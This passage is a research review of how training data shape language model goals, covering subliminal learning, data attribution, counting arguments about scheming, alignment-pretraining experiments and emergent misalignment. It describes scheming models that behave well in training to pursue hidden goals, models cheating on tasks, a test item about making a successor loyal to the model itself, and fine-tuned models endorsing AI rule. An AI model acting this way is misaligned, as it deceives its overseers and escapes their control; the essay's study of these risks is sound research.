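The same data strengthen one student model's preference for cats and weaken the other's. The effect depends on the interaction between the data and the student's starting weights, so reading the training data would not reveal the preference.

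Later experiments show that a teacher model's preference can pass to a student even when the two don't share starting weights. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned many small Pythia models on numbers generated by teacher models with a preference for a particular animal. In every condition, far more students than chance would predict had a stronger preference for that animal than every control student.

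| What teacher and student have in common | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random weights before pretraining, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random weights, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo models, which differ in architecture, so the original claim that it happens only if teacher and student share a base model was too strict. But the interaction remains, because transfer was much stronger when they did share one. This advantage was inconsistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from the numbers the teacher generated. That method can expose the student to the teacher's probabilities for animal names, which are related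 to the preference.

The effect also depends on the details of training. Nief and colleagues found that a Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standard introduction as in fine-tuning, and in 13% without it. The figure before fine-tuning was 9%. Transfer was strongest when LoRA added a moderate number of weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer in a Pythia model with all its weights trained, so subliminal learning can occur without LoRA.

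### Tracing a preference to documents without retraining

Data attribution tries to estimate what a data swap would show without the cost of retraining. The best-known method uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had been missing. For a training example z and an output q, the influence is

∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest as the weights change, and ∇L(q) is the same direction for q. If the two directions are similar, learning z also made q more likely. The matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. It is far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it. The formula assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, but it rarely does.

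Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence functions against real retraining. They removed all sentences with a certain feature from the training text, trained a second GPT-2-type model on the rest and confirmed that it had not learned the feature. For example, removing sentences that use words like "anymore" correctly in a negative context lowered accuracy on such words from 86% to 54%, close to chance. They then tested whether influence functions, applied to the model trained on the full text, would pick out the removed sentences.

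The results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the feature. The figure was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for reflexive words such as "himself", where a simple keyword search reached 100%. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still related to the feature, such as those that mentioned Paris but not France. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons also conflict, with keyword search ahead on some benchmarks and behind on others.

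Values are a harder case than grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues chose features that a filter can find and that plausibly depend on particular sentences. A preference for freedom over love may instead come from small regularities across millions of documents, so that removing any one document would make no noticeable difference. Given subliminal learning, the relevant documents may not even mention freedom or love.

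Even a perfect attribution method could not replace an architecture swap, because it only ranks the training examples of one finished network. Some document always comes first, even if the preference comes mainly from the network's design. Attribution is more useful for choosing what to change in a data swap. Researchers could use it to find documents that seem to favour freedom, remove them, and pretrain a small model on the rest. If this weakened the preference more than removing the same number of random documents did, it would be evidence that the chosen documents contributed to the preference.

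## Training text, simplicity and the goals a model learns

A model can behave well in training for more than one reason. Suppose a model assigns crews to trading runs, and in every training example the crew that a set of fairness rules would select is also the cheapest. A model that follows the rules and a model that minimises cost then earn the same reward. The training set is ambiguous between these two goals, so which one the model learns must depend on earlier training or on the bias of the network and its training procedure.

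Here, a model's goal or value means a pattern in its choices. A model values fairness over profit if it usually takes the fair action when the two conflict, including in situations its training did not cover. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used the trading crews to test for such a pattern. They fine-tuned language models on examples in which the rules, called the Charter, favoured the same choice as the lowest price, with a few exceptions in some runs. They then tested the models on cases where the two conflicted. What the models said about themselves did not reliably predict their choices. Two models endorsed the Charter about equally often in conversation, but one followed it in 90% of the conflicts and the other in 13%.

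### Counting the goals that fit

Some researchers argue that training is likely to produce schemers, models that behave well during training only because this helps them pursue some other long-term goal later. The modern form of the idea comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) draws heavily on Hubinger's work and examines the arguments at length.

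According to the counting argument, training should, other things being equal, produce a schemer, because more possible schemers than non-schemers would do well in training. A model that behaves well for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour during training would serve nearly all of them. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it. A related argument is that a learner biased towards simple solutions might arrive at a schemer, because a schemer's goal can be very simple while the intended goal has to be specific.

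Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that by the same reasoning, networks would memorise their training examples and fail on everything else. In their example, a network learns four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible sums, so almost every function that gets the 992 problems right gets almost all the others wrong. Yet trained networks also solve problems they were not trained on.

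Training can also reach the bad solutions. When researchers deliberately rewarded networks for failing on new examples, they got networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on anything else. The weights of these networks were usually close to those of networks that generalise. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of solutions doesn't indicate which one training will find, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That low estimate needs separate support, because removing a reason to expect scheming is not evidence that it won't emerge.

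They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probability of scheming then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Counting goals makes scheming almost certain, while counting only "schemes" and "does not scheme" makes it 50% likely.

Belrose and Pope also question whether a model has a goal separate from its behaviour. They use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that might be snapping at flies or at small black dots. If nearly all the dots are flies, both habits catch the same number of flies, and they think there need be no precise fact about which is the real target. But the two habits would produce different behaviour in a pond full of dots that are not flies. So when several goals fit the training data, it is still uncertain how the model will behave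 in new situations, even if it has no goal separate from its behaviour.

### Weighted counts

The main answer to Belrose and Pope is that a counting argument need not treat all solutions as equally likely. If every solution fits the training data equally well, the odds of a schemer are

Σ P(s) / Σ P(h)

where s runs over the scheming solutions, h runs over the intended ones, and P is the learner's prior. In the addition example, the correct rule has a much higher prior than the others, so a weighted count correctly predicts that the network will generalise. The success of ordinary training is therefore compatible with a weighted argument for scheming.

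In a reply beneath the essay, one commenter argues that the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same. A short specification leaves many details open, and each way of filling them in counts as another solution. For example, "Pursue some goal, and behave well for now" is short and leaves the goal open, so each possible goal adds a solution.

The odds of getting a schemer depend on the prior weight of each solution as well as the number of solutions. For illustration, suppose each solution has a prior of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, and there are 2^20 (about a million) scheming solutions for one intended solution. If each scheming solution is 10 bits longer than the intended one, the odds are 2^20 × 2^(−10), or about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a schemer. If each is 30 bits longer, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against. Nobody has measured these lengths for a real model,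 so we can't tell from the number of scheming solutions alone whether a schemer is more likely.

Deception takes more computation than honesty, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and the false story. A network has limited computation for each answer, which should count against schemers, although the same commenter thinks the effect might be tiny. Comparing scheming with memorisation may be too optimistic, since engineers spent decades finding techniques to prevent memorisation and have no comparable experience with scheming.

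*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) states that the inference holds only if there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. A learner's prior can be such a reason, so the dispute is about what that prior favours.

### What the measured simplicity bias supports

Experiments such as those of Mingard and colleagues show that small networks favour simple functions, but this supports only one premise of the simplicity argument. Two models with different goals but the same output for every input compute the same function, so the measured bias cannot favour one over the other. If their outputs differ somewhere, the bias depends on the complexity of the whole pattern of outputs. A goal such as "make as much money as possible" is short to state, but the behaviour of a model that pursues it while pretending not to whenever someone might be watching may be very complicated.

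Belrose and Pope use the same body of research to argue against scheming. They point out that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. This argument also extrapolates beyond what was measured. A rule with a single threshold is simple, yet its output can change sharply at that threshold. The strength of the networks' preference depends on the activation function and other components, and the experiments that measured it directly used networks with only a few inputs. It is also unclear what counts as a small change in a text. Adding "not" to a sentence changes only one word but can reverse the right answer, and language models learn to handle such changes.

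Belrose and Pope also argue from network design that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the chains of reasoning that scheming requires. The argument is less reassuring for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because they can spread the steps over many words.

A video game experiment gives more direct evidence about goals. Another commenter describes how Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of to the coin, which shows that training can produce an unintended goal. But "go right" is a simple goal that suited this game, far from a random draw from all the goals that would have earned the reward. When the coin appeared in random places in a few percent of training episodes, the agent learned to collect it, which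 shows that a small amount of unambiguous data can be enough to correct an unintended goal.

The measured bias is also hard to apply to language models because its prior comes from random starting weights, while fine-tuning starts from pretrained ones. A goal that would be complicated for an untrained network to learn may be simple to reach from pretrained weights if the training text described it often. The relevant prior therefore depends partly on the text.

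### Pretraining on good and bad examples of AI

If most descriptions of AI systems in the training text show them misbehaving, a model that answers as an AI assistant might learn to misbehave too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the training data across 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. They pretrained each model on about 550 billion tokens, which took about 20,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips.

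The baseline model learned from ordinary text. For a second model, the researchers replaced most text about AI, including 9% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining, with other documents. Two more models received the ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. These systems acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

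The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers averaged the results over eight versions of each prompt and put the answers in both orders. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions but not those in the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. The table shows how often, in percent, the models chose the bad action before any fine-tuning.

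| Pretraining text | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The last two models were trained on similar amounts of artificial text about AI, so the gap between them comes from how that text portrayed AI. But the documents about bad behaviour had little effect compared with ordinary text. Random answers would give 50%, so the model trained on those documents was not consistently choosing the bad action.

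The effect of the text depends on the training procedure, and the timing of the documents made a large difference. When the researchers added the documents about badly behaved AI only in a short extra stage at the end, using about a tenth as many, the figures rose to 74% and 68%.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the baseline model chose the bad action 34% of the time and the model trained on examples of good behaviour 9%. The preference had survived, but the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now also did better than the baseline. In a summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers add that further fine-tuning on harmless data moved the models back towards their earlier rates.

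This is strong evidence that pretraining text can affect such choices, although each condition was run only once because of the cost. It is less clear what the models learned. The documents closely resembled the questions, and many described an AI that considered the bad action and rejected it. Stories about virtuous AI systems in other settings had much less effect. The models may have learned which answer is expected of an AI in this kind of question. That would be compatible both with having the intended values and with scheming.

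### Attempts to extend the result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 experiment that used the same documents to train a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three were then trained in reasoning but not in safety.

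The three copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. In most tests with more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples behaved about equally well, and neither did worse than the third copy. When the copies acted as agents, for instance on programming problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making alignment a more prominent topic, however the AI in them behaved. This was not an exact replication, because the documents came after the main pretraining, but the results cast doubt on how far the effect extends beyond questions like those in the documents.

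Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that earlier training text can decide between two goals when the fine-tuning data fit both. In their toy example, two models learned the same preferences among cheeses during fine-tuning. One had earlier been trained on documents that explained those preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a preference for American products. Each model then applied the value from its own documents to things other than cheese.

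Baines and colleagues got a similar result with the trading crews, on models of up to 110 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they trained one copy of the largest model on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who followed the Charter, and another on the same amount of text about dispatchers who maximised profit. After fine-tuning on 8,192 ambiguous examples, the first copy followed the Charter in 90% of conflicts and the second chose the cheapest crew in 92%. The network and the fine-tuning data were the same for both copies, so the earlier text caused the difference.

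Then the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite goal. The Charter model now followed the Charter in only 13% of conflicts, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew in 46%. Baines and colleagues consider this surprisingly fragile. Yet the other 98% of the examples did not distinguish between the two goals, so all the evidence in the fine-tuning data favoured the opposite goal. If each of the 164 examples were only twice as likely under that goal as under the original one, together they would multiply the odds by 2^164, or about 10^49, and a prior should be overridden by evidence that strong. The fragility is still a practical concern, because real fine-tuning data probably contain some examples that reward the wrong goal.

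The training procedure also mattered. Baines and colleagues also tested a different model, replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct assignments. The Charter documents raised this model's use of the Charter by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 under supervised fine-tuning. Both figures are for a version that answered without written reasoning. The network's size may matter too, since the documents did not change the behaviour of a model with 4 billion parameters, although it received at most 50 million tokens of them. Most of these comparisons rest on a single run.

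### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) note in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that such a model can endorse rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect in three model families and in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. The fine-tuning data teach the model to write insecure code but contain nothing about politics, so something else must explain why the change is so broad.

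One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many types of character, some of them malicious, and harmful examples then make the model act as a malicious character in general. Another is that general misbehaviour is easier to learn than misbehaviour on one topic.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, tested the second explanation with 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. When they mixed in enough good advice on other topics to prevent the general misbehaviour, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. To get a model that gave bad advice only on medicine, they had to penalise any change in its behaviour on other topics. That model gave bad advice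 on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones.

The general solution fitted the medical examples better than the narrow one and needed a smaller change to the weights. Random noise in the added weights also damaged it less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became generally misaligned.

It is odd that a generally misaligned model is better at predicting bad medical advice than a narrowly misaligned one. In a comment on the results, one of the researchers suggests that a narrow model has to recognise medical questions and incurs a high loss when it fails. In a hypothetical case, a general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69. A narrow model gives it 0.7 in nine cases out of ten and 0.001 in the tenth, when it misses the topic. The narrow model's average probability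 is higher, at 0.63, but its average loss is also higher, at 1.01. The researchers had not yet tested this explanation, and another commenter doubts it because language models are very good at recognising medical questions.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. None of these schedules produced a model that fitted the advice equally well and behaved clearly better. This result agrees with Turner, Soligo and colleagues' account, but the experiment tested only one kind of change to the training procedure.

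### Doubts about a single evil character

The misbehaviour is less uniform than the word "character" suggests. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful answers in one combination of topic and task, such as medical tutoring. The harm spread more to the same task on other topics than to other tasks on the same topic.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, could predict before fine-tuning a model which questions it would later answer harmfully. They measured how far each test question lay from the average fine-tuning question in the original model's internal representation. The closer the question, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and data. The correlations were calculated on averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which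 makes them look stronger than they are for single questions. Models told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

The form of the data also mattered. Rewriting medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, reduced the rate of misalignment by about half on average. Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data, not the adoption of an evil character. Their results count against a character that switches on for all questions at once, but are compatible with one that the model adopts more strongly when a question resembles its fine-tuning data.

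*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers matched the lengths, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. How permanent such a change appears may therefore depend on superficial features of the data.

### Where the ease comes from

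Even if general misbehaviour is easier to learn, the reason could lie in the architecture, the training procedure or the pretraining text. A small invented model shows how pretraining could be responsible. Fine-tuning adjusts two weights, u and v, which both start at zero. The first makes answers harmful on every topic, and the second only on medical ones:

harm on medical questions = a·u + b·v

harm on other questions = a·u

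Pretraining has fixed a and b, which set how strongly each weight acts. Gradient descent on medical questions raises u and v in the ratio a to b. When harm on medical questions reaches 1, harm on other questions is

a² / (a² + b²)

If a is 3 and b is 1, the result is 0.9, so the harm spreads almost completely. If a is 1 and b is 3, the result is 0.1. The design, the fine-tuning data and the optimiser are the same in both cases. In the first case, the general solution also requires a smaller change to the weights, as Turner, Soligo and colleagues found in real models.

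The alternative is that networks learn any general change more easily than a conditional one. A model that becomes harmful on every topic does not have to learn to connect its behaviour to the topic. One commenter reports that it takes less data to change a model's overall style than to teach it to behave differently when a password appears. If that holds for any network and any pretraining text, networks have a built-in bias towards general changes.

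Some evidence suggests that the breadth of emergent misalignment comes from the training text. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found emergent misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks, and eliminated it with documents that broke the association between such cheating and bad behaviour in general. By contrast, Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI did not reduce emergent misalignment. Both results make sense if the breadth depends on which kinds of bad behaviour the text associates with one another, rather than on how often it shows AI behaving well. Zhang and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned model tended to misbehave on the same questions as the pretrained model. But the correlation was only about 0.3, so the pretrained model's behaviour explains little of the variation.

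Askin and colleagues came closest to a controlled test by pretraining a small GPT-2 from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two acceptable answers, such as the first or last item of a sequence, and they labelled one of them "misaligned". They trained the model to give the other answer everywhere, then fine-tuned it on the misaligned answer in one topic and task. The behaviour spread to other topics even though neither answer was harmful, so it can spread without malicious characters. On the hardest task, raising the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% increased the spread from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%.

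That experiment varied how common the misaligned answers were. A better test of the explanation based on character types would keep their share at one half and vary whether they cluster in the same documents. In one set of pretraining documents, each document would give the same type of answer on every topic, as a consistently careless author might. In the other set, the type would vary at random from topic to topic within each document. The table shows what each explanation predicts after fine-tuning on one topic.

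| Pretraining documents | Breadth learned from the text | Built-in bias towards general changes |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of answer throughout | Wide spread | Wide spread |
| Type varies between topics | Little spread | Wide spread |

If the spread were wide in both cases, researchers could repeat the experiment with a recurrent network and with another optimiser to test whether the bias comes from the transformer or from the training procedure. They would also need to control for the stage that teaches the model to give the aligned answer everywhere. That stage shifts the model's answers on every topic in the same direction at once, and could create the link between topics that the experiment is meant to detect.
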